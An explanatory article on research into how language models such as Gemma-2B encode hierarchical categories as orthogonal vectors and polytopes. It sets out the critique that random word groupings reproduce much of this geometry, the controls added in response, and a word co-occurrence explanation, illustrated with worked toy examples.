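Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" define a gender direction because they differ in gender and little else. No such pairs exist for "is an animal", because no word means the same as "dog" except that it isn't an animal. Park and colleagues extended their theory to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They assign a vector to each category in a taxonomy and prove that certain differences between these vectors are at right angles. They test the predictions on 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by "is a" relations. The paper is also a main source for the claim that kinds of animal form a polytope.

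Earlier researchers doubted that ordinary vectors could represent hierarchies. According to Lee and colleagues, this doubt led some of them to represent words as boxes, or as points in hyperbolic space, where volume grows fast enough with distance to fit a branching tree. Park and colleagues found no hyperbolic structure in the models they studied.

### Concepts without an opposite

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, with these vectors after whitening:

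| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| robin | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| rose | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| oak | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

The direction (1, 1, 0, 0) separates the animals from the plants, since its inner product is 2 with both animals and 0 with both plants. But if we pair animals with plants, as with gender, the differences share no direction. The difference between "dog" and "rose" is (0, 2, −2, 0), which is at right angles to the difference between "robin" and "oak", (2, 0, 0, −2).

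Park and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of binary concept. A contrast compares two attributes, such as plant and animal. A feature is the presence or absence of one attribute, such as being an animal.

Their earlier definition of a steering vector is too weak for features, because it requires only causally separable concepts (those that can vary independently) to stay unchanged. For example, the vector (1, 1.5, 0, 0) raises the score of "robin" by 2 and that of "dog" by 3. This makes animals more likely, but it also multiplies the odds of "dog" over "robin" by 2.7. The old definition allows this because a plant can't be a mammal, so being a mammal is not separable from being an animal.

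The new definition also requires the vector to leave subordinate concepts unchanged. One attribute is subordinate to another if its set of tokens is a subset of the other's, as mammals are a subset of animals. A concept with several values is subordinate to another concept if all its values fall under a single value of the other. For example, the choice between dog and cat is subordinate to the choice between mammal and non-mammal, because dogs and cats are both mammals, but the choice between dog and eagle is not subordinate to the choice between mammal and bird, because dogs are mammals and eagles are birds.

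"Unchanged" here means that the odds between the values of the subordinate concept stay the same. Suppose an activation gives each of the four tokens a probability of 25%. Adding (1, 1, 0, 0) to it raises "robin" and "dog" to 44% each and lowers "rose" and "oak" to 6% each. The animal tokens are now more likely, but "robin" is still as likely as "dog".

### Why the vector has a length

Under the stronger definition, the animal vector's inner product with a token can take only two values, a higher one for all animals and a lower one for everything else. The choice between "dog" and "robin" is subordinate to "animal", so adding the vector must leave the odds between them unchanged. The vector must therefore have the same inner product with both tokens. The same reasoning applies to any two animals, and to any two tokens that are not animals. In a conference talk, Park and colleagues gave the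 example that "tiger" and "dog" must fall on one point along the animal direction, and "flower" and "car" on another.

The lower value can be set to zero. Subtracting one fixed vector from every token vector changes all the scores for a given activation by the same amount, which the softmax ignores, so we can choose the origin freely. If u is the animal direction, scaled to length 1, and g(y) is the whitened vector of token y, then with a suitable origin

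u · g(y) = b if y is an animal, and 0 otherwise

where b is a positive number. This is the paper's Theorem 4. A direction has no natural length, since any positive multiple of it will do, but b measures how far the animals are from all other words. Park and colleagues use it as the length, and define the vector of a concept w as v(w) = b u.

In the example, the animal direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and its inner product with each animal is 1.41. Multiplying the direction by this inner product gives v(animal) = (1, 1, 0, 0). The same procedure gives (2, 0, 0, 0) for bird, (0, 2, 0, 0) for mammal and (0, 0, 1, 1) for plant. Here each concept's vector is also the average of its tokens' vectors.

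Because the vectors' lengths are fixed, we can add and subtract concepts. The contrast from plant to animal is v(animal) − v(plant) = (1, 1, −1, −1). Adding it raises each animal's score by 2 and lowers each plant's score by 2.

Park and colleagues expect training to produce only approximate versions of these vectors. The inner products should scatter around b for animals and around 0 for other words, with a spread small enough to keep the two groups apart.

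### Four right angles

Theorem 8 states four relations between the vectors of a hierarchy. To illustrate the fourth, we need a third level, "organism". It covers all four tokens, so its vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) if the rest of the vocabulary lies in other dimensions.

| These are at right angles | Example | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| A parent, and the step from it to a child | animal; mammal − animal | (1, 1, 0, 0) · (−1, 1, 0, 0) = 0 |
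| A parent, and the difference between two of its children | animal; bird − mammal | (1, 1, 0, 0) · (2, −2, 0, 0) = 0 |
| The difference between two parents, and between two children of one of them | plant − animal; bird − mammal | (−1, −1, 1, 1) · (2, −2, 0, 0) = 0 |
| Two successive steps down the hierarchy | animal − organism; bird − animal | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) · (1, −1, 0, 0) = 0 |

The first relation follows from the effect of using the step from animal to mammal as a steering vector. By Theorem 4, this step has the same inner product with every mammal, a lower one with every other animal, and zero with everything else, so adding it makes mammals more likely relative to other animals. The animal vector must not affect the choice between mammals and other animals, because that choice is subordinate to "animal". Under the causal inner product, a vector that leaves a concept unchanged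 is at right angles to the vector that changes it, so the animal vector is at right angles to the step from animal to mammal.

The second relation follows from the first. The animal vector is at right angles to both bird − animal and mammal − animal, so it is also at right angles to their difference, bird − mammal.

The third requires the plant vector, like the animal vector, to be at right angles to bird − mammal. It is, because birds and mammals are both non-plants, and the plant vector must leave the odds between non-plants unchanged. Since both vectors are at right angles to bird − mammal, their difference is too.

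The fourth uses Pythagoras' theorem. The first relation implies that the squared length of a step from a parent to any of its descendants is the descendant's squared length minus the parent's. In the example, the squared lengths of organism, animal and bird are 1, 2 and 4. The squared lengths of the steps are therefore 1 from organism to animal, 2 from animal to bird, and 3 from organism directly to bird. Since 1 + 2 = 3, the two shorter steps meet at a right angle.

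All four relations involve differences between vectors, so they depend on the vectors having the right lengths. If we rescaled every vector to length 1, the step from animal to mammal would be (−0.71, 0.29, 0, 0), and its inner product with the animal vector would be −0.29.

The theorem puts a parent's vector at right angles to the step from parent to child, not to the child's vector. In the example, animal and mammal are at 45 degrees, because the mammal vector contains the animal vector. *From Flat to Hierarchical* paraphrases the theorem as requiring concept vectors from different levels to be at right angles, which holds only if the vector for "mammal" stands for the step from animal to mammal. With that convention, we can write bird as the sum of organism, the step from organism to animal, and the step from animal to bird, all at right angles to one another.

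### Categories as polytopes

A concept such as "kind of animal" has several possible values, each with its own vector. Park and colleagues define the concept's representation as the convex hull of these vectors.

They prove that if the model can give the values any combination of probabilities, the values' vectors form a simplex, with a new dimension for each extra value. If the vectors for bird, mammal and fish lay on one line, no movement along it could make fish more likely without also changing the odds of bird over mammal. If they form a triangle, we can move towards the fish corner at right angles to the side between bird and mammal, which leaves those odds unchanged.

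Theorem 4 leads to the same conclusion more directly. Every fish token has a positive inner product with the fish vector and an inner product of zero with the bird and mammal vectors. Its inner product with any linear combination of the bird and mammal vectors is therefore also zero, so the fish vector can't be such a combination. Any set of categories that don't overlap will form a simplex if each has an exact vector. This applies to kinds of animal, to broad categories such as animal, plant and mineral, and to the paper's example of an unnatural concept, whose values are "dog", "sandwich" and "running". The polytope therefore reflects how many values the concept has, not how specific they are.

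By the same argument, days of the week on a flat circle cannot have exact vectors. Seven points need six dimensions to form a simplex, and a flat circle lies in only two. On the circle, adding Monday's vector raises Tuesday's score more than Thursday's, which changes the odds between those two days. Under the definition, Monday's vector must leave those odds unchanged. If a model encodes weekdays only as a circle, this theory does not describe them.

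In Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues plotted the tokens for mammals, birds and fish in the space that the three category vectors span. The tokens clustered around the corners of a triangle perpendicular to the animal vector, while most of the vocabulary lay near the origin. WordNet divides animals into unfamiliar groups such as chordates and aquatic vertebrates, so for these plots the researchers had ChatGPT list animals and plants. They checked the lists by hand and sorted the animals into six familiar classes.

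The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because they show the same words the authors used to compute the category vectors. With 2,048 dimensions and far fewer words, it is easy to find vectors that separate almost any groups of words. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports similar polytopes and right angles for groups of words that have no meaning in common. The better evidence comes from words the authors left out when they computed the vectors.

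### Estimating a vector for each category

The main experiment used the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. For each WordNet category, the team collected every word in it or in any category below it, so "dog" counts as a mammal, an animal and an organism. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and used only tokens that begin with a space, which are whole words or the beginnings of words. They kept categories with at least 50 such tokens, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. They also ran the noun experiments on Llama-3-8B.

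The theory asks for a direction along which the words of a category share one value, well away from zero. The team looked for it with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain that this method chooses the direction u that maximises

(u · μ)² / (uᵀ Σ u)

where μ is the average of the category's token vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. The numerator is the squared distance of the average from zero along u, and the denominator is the spread of the words along u. The solution is the direction of Σ⁻¹μ.

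Suppose three animal words lie at (2.1, 1), (1.9, −1) and (2, 3). Their average is (2, 1), but only their first coordinates are close together. The method therefore gives the second coordinate almost no weight and produces a vector close to (2, 0). In the experiment, a simple average separated a category's words from other words less cleanly than this method did, because the readings for the category's words were more spread out.

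A category may have only 50 words, too few to estimate how every pair of the 2,048 coordinates varies together. Park and colleagues used a standard correction that pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards one with equal variance in every direction. The vectors for smaller categories depend more on this correction.

### Testing the vectors on new words

For each category, the team computed the vector from 70% of the words and tested it on the remaining 30%. They calculated each word's reading as v(w) · g(y) / |v(w)|², which should be 1 for words in the category and 0 for all others. The average reading is exactly 1 by construction for the words used to compute the vector, so only the held-out words provide a test.

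For most noun categories, the average reading was close to 1 for held-out words and close to 0 for random words. Results were similar for verbs and for the nouns in Llama-3. When the team shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the readings of held-out words fell to around 0. The words of a category therefore share a component in these models, and a vector estimated from some of them can be used to identify the others. Nava and Wyart repeated the test on Gemma-2B and also found higher readings for held-out words than for random ones.

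The test is easier than it looks because the team split word forms rather than whole nouns, so "dog" can be used to estimate the vector while "dogs" and "Dog" are held out. If a noun has four forms and each has a 70% chance of being used in the estimate, then for any held-out form there is a 97% chance that at least one of the other three was used. The vector could then do well by matching "dogs" to "dog", without capturing anything that dogs share with cats. Shuffling does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between "dog" and "dogs". Keeping all forms of a noun on the same side of the split would be a stricter test.

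Random words are also an easy comparison. A good mammal vector should give a reading of 0 for birds as well as for tables, but a random sample contains few words for birds.

There is some reason to think birds would not score 0. Park and colleagues compared the vectors of different categories and found that closely related ones, such as siblings under one parent, tend to point in similar directions. When they shuffled the tokens, the similarity between siblings disappeared, so it reflects meaning. The similarity doesn't follow from the theorem, although they present it as a prediction of the theory because bird and mammal both contain the animal vector. In the four-token example, bird is (1, 1, 0, 0) + (1, −1, 0, 0) and mammal is (1, 1, 0, 0) + (−1, 1, 0, 0). The shared part adds 2 to their inner product and the opposed parts subtract 2, so the two vectors are at right angles.

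The similarity may even be evidence that Gemma's vectors are not exact. If the mammal vector points partly towards birds, it probably gives birds a positive reading, while Theorem 4 requires a reading of zero. A mammal probe based on this vector could then misclassify birds as weak examples of mammals.

The team also found that, across the noun hierarchy, the parent vector was nearly perpendicular to the step from parent to child, with a cosine close to 0. Successive steps down the hierarchy were also nearly perpendicular to each other. Without whitening, the parent vector and the step to its child were no longer close to perpendicular, so the result depends on the causal inner product. Right angles can also appear in hierarchies made from shuffled or random categories, which makes the result harder to interpret.

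### Changing the model's scores

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the vector for a broad contrast, scaled to length 1, to an activation. The table gives the average change in log-odds, with the standard deviation across word pairs, for the broad contrast and for a more specific contrast within one side of it.

| Vector added | Change in that contrast | Specific contrast | Change in the specific contrast |
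|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The first row shows the pattern the theory predicts: the odds of an animal word over a plant word increase about 170-fold for a typical pair, while the odds of a reptile word over a mammal word barely change on average.

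The averages hide changes in individual pairs. The change in log-odds has a standard deviation of 1.22, so adding the plant-to-animal vector often changes the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by a factor of three in either direction. Theorem 4 requires the odds to stay the same for every pair. An arbitrary vector would produce a similar spread. Whitened token vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, so adding any vector of length 1 changes the log-odds between two random tokens with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The table therefore shows that the vectors have a large effect on their targets, but not that they disturb the specific contrasts less than a random vector would.

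The effects on the targets may also be inflated, because the team estimated these vectors from all the words in each category, including those in the table. The effect is almost three times as large for scientists and contestants as for plants and animals. The theory could explain this difference, because it predicts longer vectors for narrower categories, but smaller categories are also easier to overfit.

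This calculation did not involve running any text through the model. Adding a vector at the last layer changes the log-odds between two tokens by the inner product of that vector with the difference between the two token vectors, so the change is the same for every prompt. The calculation is therefore less direct evidence about behaviour than the experiment in which a gender vector changed "king" to "queen" in real sentences.

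Even a perfect contrast vector can have side effects that log-odds don't show. Suppose that after "He is my", a model gives "father" a probability of 60%, "friend" 39.4% and "mother" 0.6%. A vector that lowers the score of "father" and raises that of "mother" by the same amount leaves the score of "friend" unchanged. However, the probability of "friend" rises to 77% by the time "father" and "mother" are equally likely, because both then have low scores compared with "friend". It returns to 39.4% only when "mother" reaches 60%.

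In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) conclude that a flat geometry is not enough to capture how a softmax encodes meaning. When they added a probe vector to steer Gemma-3-4B from verbs like "maintain" to forms like "maintains", the unrelated word "to" became more likely partway through. They propose measuring distance by how much the output probabilities change. Three of them also wrote the paper on hierarchies, which treats the whitened space as flat.

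### Where specific concepts differ

In this theory, specific concepts are encoded in the same way as broad ones. "Animal" and "mammal" each have one vector that can be read with an inner product and added to an activation. A set of alternatives forms a shape with one vertex for each alternative, so "plant or animal" gives a line segment and "mammal, bird, fish or reptile" gives a tetrahedron. "Robin or sparrow" would also give a line segment, although it is a much more specific distinction than "plant or animal".

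This counts against the strong claim that the more specific a concept is, the less linear its encoding. The comparison is close to fair because it uses the same yes-or-no test for all 957 categories, in the same layer of the same model. Broad categories have more words than specific ones, though, which makes their vectors easier to estimate. The paper plots the readings category by category but does not report whether they become less accurate further down the hierarchy. Checking this with equal numbers of words at each level would test the strong claim directly.

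The experiment also covers only concepts from the top to the middle of the hierarchy, because each category needs at least 50 tokens. If each noun has four forms, that takes about 13 nouns. This excludes "robin", which has only a few forms, so the results provide little evidence about the most specific concepts.

Categories that don't overlap each need their own dimension to have exact vectors, and Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens. It could have exact vectors for a few dozen broad categories, but not for every individual word. Some overlap is unavoidable, so a vector for "robin" would also respond slightly to other words. Narrow categories are harder to represent exactly because there are always more of them than broad ones, but each could still have an approximate vector.

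The theory also predicts that a child's vector is at least as long as its parent's, because the step from parent to child is at right angles to the parent. In the example, the lengths are 1 for organism, 1.41 for animal and 2 for bird. But averaging fewer random vectors also gives a longer result, so finding longer vectors for specific concepts would not show that the model treats them differently.

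### Single tokens and the last layer

Every result in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) concerns the fixed vectors that a model attaches to tokens at its output, so the method only works for concepts that have single-token examples. The paper gives the example of Babe Ruth, a baseball player whose name takes more than one token. The names of most people, places and species also take more than one token, so the method misses many of the specific concepts that would be most useful for testing the strong claim.

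Unembedding vectors also don't change with context. "Bat" has the same vector in a sentence about caves as in one about baseball, and WordNet lists it under both animals and equipment. A category therefore includes some words that usually mean something outside it, which adds noise to the estimates. For their own experiments, Nava and Wyart kept only words with a single meaning among the candidates.

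The restriction to the last layer is harder to remove. An activation in an earlier layer passes through further layers before it affects the output, so there is no equivalent set of vectors to whiten. Park and colleagues leave open how to measure the geometry of these earlier layers. Their results therefore describe how Gemma's output vocabulary is organised, and separate experiments are needed to find out whether the model uses the same hierarchy while processing text.

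## The same geometry in made-up categories

In 2024 Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and three colleagues ran Park's code on meaningless categories and got much the same plots. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they conclude that right angles and polytopes would appear for almost any grouping of words in a space with this many dimensions. If so, the polytope formed by kinds of animal is weak evidence of how a model encodes specific concepts, because meaningless categories form one too. Park's team then added new controls, and only some of the original findings pass them.

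### Emotions, nonsense and random numbers

Golechha's team kept the code and settings unchanged but replaced the lists of animals with ChatGPT-generated words for six kinds of emotion, including joy ("mirth", "bliss", "relief") and sadness ("anguish", "nostalgia", "melancholy"). The team plotted these words in the plane spanned by two vectors, one for sadness and one for all emotions. They expected the joy words to have negative values on the sadness axis, since joy is the opposite of sadness, but the words clustered around zero.

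This is the weakest of their tests, because the theory predicts a result of zero. By Theorem 4, every word outside a category scores zero on that category's vector, whether it is an opposite or just unrelated. The opposition should show up in the contrast, v(joy) − v(sadness), where words for joy score positive and words for sadness negative. Adding this contrast steers from sadness to joy and subtracting it steers back, which answers another objection from Golechha's team, that nobody can steer both ways if opposites are at right angles. Subtracting the sadness vector alone does make sad words less likely without favouring joyful words over words for furniture.

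Kiho Park replied that the plot didn't use a vector for joy. When he estimated one from the same word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the typical size for two unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Joy and sadness therefore share something, presumably what emotion words have in common. The plot's caption also described the sadness vector as perpendicular to the difference between the sadness and joy vectors. Park measured a cosine of 0.68 between the sadness vector and that difference, and Theorem 8 would imply a right angle only if joy were a kind of sadness.

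The nonsense test is harder to rebut. It uses five groups of about 100 unrelated words each. One group starts with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", and another with "banjo", "skyscraper", "avocado", "sphinx" and "teacup". Each group's words clustered together, the groups formed the corners of a simplex, and the plots of right angles looked like those for animals.

For the last test, the team went back to the real animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, so the vector for "dog" had no more in common with the one for "cat" than with the one for "toaster". The right angles and polytopes appeared again, so a model doesn't need to learn anything to produce them.

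### Why whitening helps

Whitening removes correlations between coordinates, which tends to spread the token vectors apart. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "dog" at (2, 1) and "cat" at (2, −1). Their cosine is 0.6, because both have a large first coordinate. If we skip the usual step of subtracting the average, whitening divides each coordinate by its typical size, which is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The tokens move to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

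Golechha's team shows that if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its tokens perpendicular. (If we subtract the average, the tokens end up at equal distances from one another instead, which is equivalent because the theory lets us move the origin.) The relations in Theorem 8 would then hold for any made-up hierarchy.

The vocabulary of robin, dog, rose and oak, with vectors (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), already has this property. Let us call robins and roses "bleggs", and dogs and oaks "rubes", which are the names Golechha's team uses for its own invented categories. Averaging the tokens gives v(blegg) = (1, 0, 1, 0) and v(rube) = (0, 1, 0, 1), while organism stays at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). All four relations survive:

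blegg · (robin − blegg) = (1, 0, 1, 0) · (1, 0, −1, 0) = 0

blegg · (robin − rose) = (1, 0, 1, 0) · (2, 0, −2, 0) = 0

(rube − blegg) · (robin − rose) = (−1, 1, −1, 1) · (2, 0, −2, 0) = 0

(blegg − organism) · (robin − blegg) = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) · (1, 0, −1, 0) = 0

The post's own example sorts six letters of the alphabet into two groups of three, bleggs and rubes. It mistakenly adds the letters' vectors instead of averaging them. If each letter's vector has length 1, the inner product of the blegg vector with the step from it to one of its letters is then 1 − 3 = −2, when it should be 0. Averaging the vectors corrects this error, and the post's argument still holds.

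### Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions

Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular by chance. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For Gemma this is 0.022, so about two thirds of random pairs are within 1.3 degrees of a right angle. Golechha's team concludes that near-perpendicular concept vectors are informative only if they are clearly closer to a right angle than random vectors typically are.

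Made-up categories form polytopes just as easily. Three categories form a triangle, which is two-dimensional. A random point in 2,048 dimensions has no chance of landing on it, so a fourth category almost always becomes a new corner. Even with more categories than dimensions, a new random point would probably fall outside the convex hull of the others until the number of categories had more than 300 digits.

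This explains why the categories form a simplex, but the nonsense words gather at its corners because each word helped determine where its corner is. Whitened token vectors have an average squared length of 2,048, one unit for each dimension. If we average 100 unrelated vectors, the mean vector has a squared length of about 2,048 / 100, or 20.5. Each of the 100 words contributes a hundredth of its own vector to the mean, so its inner product with the mean is also about 20.5. Dividing that inner product by the mean's squared length gives a reading of about 1, the value the theory predicts for a word in the category. Words outside the group have readings around 0, and the spread in both cases is only 0.22, so a plot would show two clearly separated clusters.

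Smaller groups of words produce tighter clusters. The same calculation gives a spread of 0.16 for 50 unrelated words and 0.70 for 1,000. Specific categories contain fewer words than broad ones, so if a plot shows the same words that were used in the estimate, chance alone makes the specific categories look like sharper corners. Anyone comparing such plots across a hierarchy could mistake this for a difference in how the model encodes broad and specific concepts.

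A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raised a further problem with the two-dimensional plots. Park's team computed the animal vector from a set of words that includes the mammals, so mammals are bound to score high on both the animal and mammal axes. In the nonsense version, "penguin" likewise counts towards both its own group and all the groups together, so the reader asked why anyone would expect either plot to look different.

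After checking the code, the reader added that the vertical axis seemed to be the mammal vector minus its component along the animal vector, which makes the two axes perpendicular whatever the data are. To test the theorem with such a plot, we have to check its prediction that the tip of the mammal vector lies directly above the tip of the animal vector. The objection weakens both sides, because Golechha's team copied the design of the plots it was criticising.

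### Right angles from nested lists

High dimensions alone do not explain why a parent's vector is at right angles to the step from parent to child. The step is the child's vector minus the parent's, so if the two vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine between parent and step is −0.71, whereas a right angle has a cosine of 0.

The right angle appears when the child's words are also among the parent's words, as Park and colleagues show in an appendix to the third version of their paper. Suppose a parent category has 200 unrelated words, and we pick 50 of them to be its child. The parent's average has a squared length of 2,048 / 200, or 10.2. Each of the 50 shared words makes up a fiftieth of the child's average and a two-hundredth of the parent's, so the inner product of the two averages is

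50 × 2,048 / (50 × 200) = 10.2

Subtracting the parent's squared length leaves zero, so the parent is perpendicular to the step from parent to child. The cosine between parent and child in this example is 0.5. A child can thus strongly resemble its parent, and the step between them can be perpendicular to the parent as Theorem 8 predicts, even when the words in both categories are unrelated to one another.

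### The added controls

Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and announced a second version with more. By the third version, the paper also included the experiments on Llama-3, the comparison without whitening, and the calculation of how broad vectors affect specific contrasts.

One control replaces each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child is then far from zero, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the right angles. But a random category rarely contains the child's words, so this control can't show whether the right angles come from the categories' meanings or just from the child's word list being contained in the parent's.

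The shuffled control keeps all of Gemma's token vectors but assigns them to the wrong tokens, so "dog" might get the vector for "France". The vectors keep their lengths and overall distribution, whitening has the same effect as before, and the word lists stay nested. Shuffling removes only the link between a word and its vector, so it is a closer comparison than a matrix of random numbers. With shuffled vectors, the parent was still nearly perpendicular to the step, which confirms much of what Golechha's team had argued.

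The team then repeated the comparison with word samples that were no longer nested. They estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words, so many words in the child's sample were missing from the parent's. The cosine moved to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with Gemma's real vectors.

| Measurement | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the words used in the estimate | 1 | 1 |
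| Reading of held-out words | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine of parent and step to child, all words | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same cosine, separate 70% samples | near 0 | around −0.2 |
| Similarity of parent and child | clearly positive | clearly positive |
| Similarity of siblings | clearly positive | near 0 |

Park takes the result with separate samples as evidence that the right angles reflect the semantic hierarchy. A cosine of −0.2 is about nine times the typical size for random vectors, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But it may show only that the words in a category have something in common.

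The example of the 200 unrelated words shows why. The average of a sample of 140 has a squared length of 14.6, compared with 10.2 for all 200, because averaging fewer random vectors cancels less of the noise. Its inner product with the child's average is still 10.2 on average, which is now less than the squared length, so the cosine becomes −0.16. For a child half the size of its parent, it would be −0.24. Both values are close to the one Park's team found for shuffled vectors.

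The vectors for real animal words share a component, so two different samples of them have nearly the same average. Splitting the words would therefore keep the cosine near its original value whether or not that value had anything to do with hierarchy.

The original value is also partly fixed by arithmetic. If every word of the parent belongs to exactly one child, the children's averages, weighted by size, average to the parent's. With the same weights, the steps from parent to children average to zero, and so do their inner products with the parent, whatever the vectors are. Individual steps can still be far from perpendicular to the parent. If two equally large children have averages (3, 1) and (1, −1), the parent's is (2, 0), and its inner products with the two steps are 2 and −2. The result is informative because the cosines are close to zero for individual categories, not just on average.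 Testing whether that depends on the hierarchy would require a comparison with false parents made by combining real categories.

### Why held-out words are better evidence

Even after shuffling, the words used to estimate a category's vector have a reading of 1, but held-out words do not. If a category has 100 unrelated words and we estimate its vector from 70 of them, the average reading of the 30 held-out words will almost always be within 0.07 of zero. In Gemma, held-out words had readings near 1. Whitening and the number of dimensions can't explain this, because both are the same for the shuffled vectors.

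The similarity of sibling categories, which the theorem does not predict, is good evidence for the same reason. Birds and mammals have separate word lists, so shared words cannot explain why their vectors are similar, and with shuffled vectors they are nearly perpendicular.

Some of the high readings may still come from matching "dogs" to "dog", and the held-out test doesn't measure hierarchy. A list of kitchen objects or words from sports reports might pass, because the words only need to share a component.

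In 2026, Nava and Wyart repeated the tests on word vectors built only from how often words occur together, without a language model. Held-out words again had higher readings than random or shuffled words, and parents were again roughly perpendicular to the steps towards their children. Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry need not be evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchies, such as a separate way of encoding "is a" relations. Meaning still matters in their account, because related words appear alongside similar words.

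The two teams still disagreed when they presented their work at the same conference in April 2025. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* claimed in its poster that "similar results can be obtained from random data", while Park and colleagues repeated their claims about polytopes and right angles in a talk that included the shuffled control. The poster's claim is correct for the polytopes, and for the right angles when the word lists are nested, but wrong for held-out words and siblings.

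Plotting held-out words could show whether the polytope is meaningful. If the triangle's corners represent mammals, birds and fish, new members of those categories should land near them, while new members of the nonsense groups should land near the origin. Without such a test, a tetrahedron for "mammal, bird, fish or reptile" isn't evidence that specific concepts have a more complex encoding than broad ones, because four random lists of words would also form one.

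## Word co-occurrence and the order from broad to specific

Only the results for held-out words and sibling categories hold up in the comparison with random words. They show that words with related meanings share components in Gemma's output layer. Nava and Wyart trace these components to the training text, where words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other. They use this regularity to derive the main axes along which word vectors differ, with the broadest distinctions first. In their account, broad concepts are easier to detect because they include many words, and a specific concept can be just as linear but harder to detect.

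### From word counts to coordinates

Nava and Wyart counted how often pairs of nouns occur within 16 words of each other in the English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P_ij be the share of all these pairs that consists of words i and j, and P_i the overall share of word i. If words fell at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. They measure the departure from chance as

M_ij = 2 (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

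The score is 0 for two words that appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 for words that appear together three times as often as that, and −2 for words that never appear together. It can't exceed 2.

The distance between two words is the number of "is a" links on the path between them. "Bird" is one link from "animal" and two from "fish", because the path runs up to "animal" and down again. Averaged over many pairs, the score falls with distance roughly as

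f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235 d)

| Links apart | Example of the distance | f(d) | Times as often as chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 |

The values come from the fitted curve, not from counts of these words. The first row means that a word that has just appeared is far more likely than chance to appear again soon. The theory replaces each pair's score with the average for pairs at the same distance, which ignores a lot of variation between pairs.

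To get from scores to vectors, the theory uses word2vec, the method behind the "king" and "queen" analogies of 2013. Word2vec learns one fixed vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Dhruva Karkada and colleagues had shown that a simplified version of this training brings the inner products of the word vectors as close as possible to M, so we can calculate the vectors from the eigenvectors of M without training.

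An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying the list by M scales every number by the same factor, the eigenvalue λ. If we scale the eigenvector φ so that its squared entries sum to 1, word i has the coordinate √λ φ_i on that eigenvector's axis. The squared coordinates of all the words on the axis then sum to λ, so the words spread out most along the axes with the largest eigenvalues.

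### Seven words on a tree

Suppose the vocabulary has seven words. "Organism" is at the top, "plant" and "animal" are below it, "flower" and "tree" are below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are below "animal".

To find the axis that separates birds from fish, we can try the list with 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the other words. Multiplying by M gives "bird" the value

f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

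and "fish" the value −1.80. Every other word is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so the two contributions cancel and leave 0. The result is the original list times 1.80, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The same calculation gives 1.80 for "flower" against "tree".

The split between plants and animals involves six words. Let "plant" have the value a, and "flower" and "tree" the value b. The words on the animal side have the same values with a minus sign, and "organism" has 0. Multiplying by M gives "plant" the value

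a f(0) + 2b f(1) − a f(2) − 2b f(3) = 1.80a + 1.05b

and "flower" the value

a f(1) + b f(0) + b f(2) − a f(3) − 2b f(4) = 0.52a + 2.11b

For an eigenvector, these must equal λa and λb, which requires

(1.80 − λ)(2.11 − λ) = 1.05 × 0.52

The larger solution is λ = 2.71, with a about 15% larger than b. The full set of eigenvalues is:

| Pattern across the seven words | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven on the same side | 3.47 |
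| Plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Mainly organism against the four lowest words | 1.73 |
| Plant, bird and fish against animal, flower and tree | 1.20 |
| Plant and animal against the rest | 1.06 |

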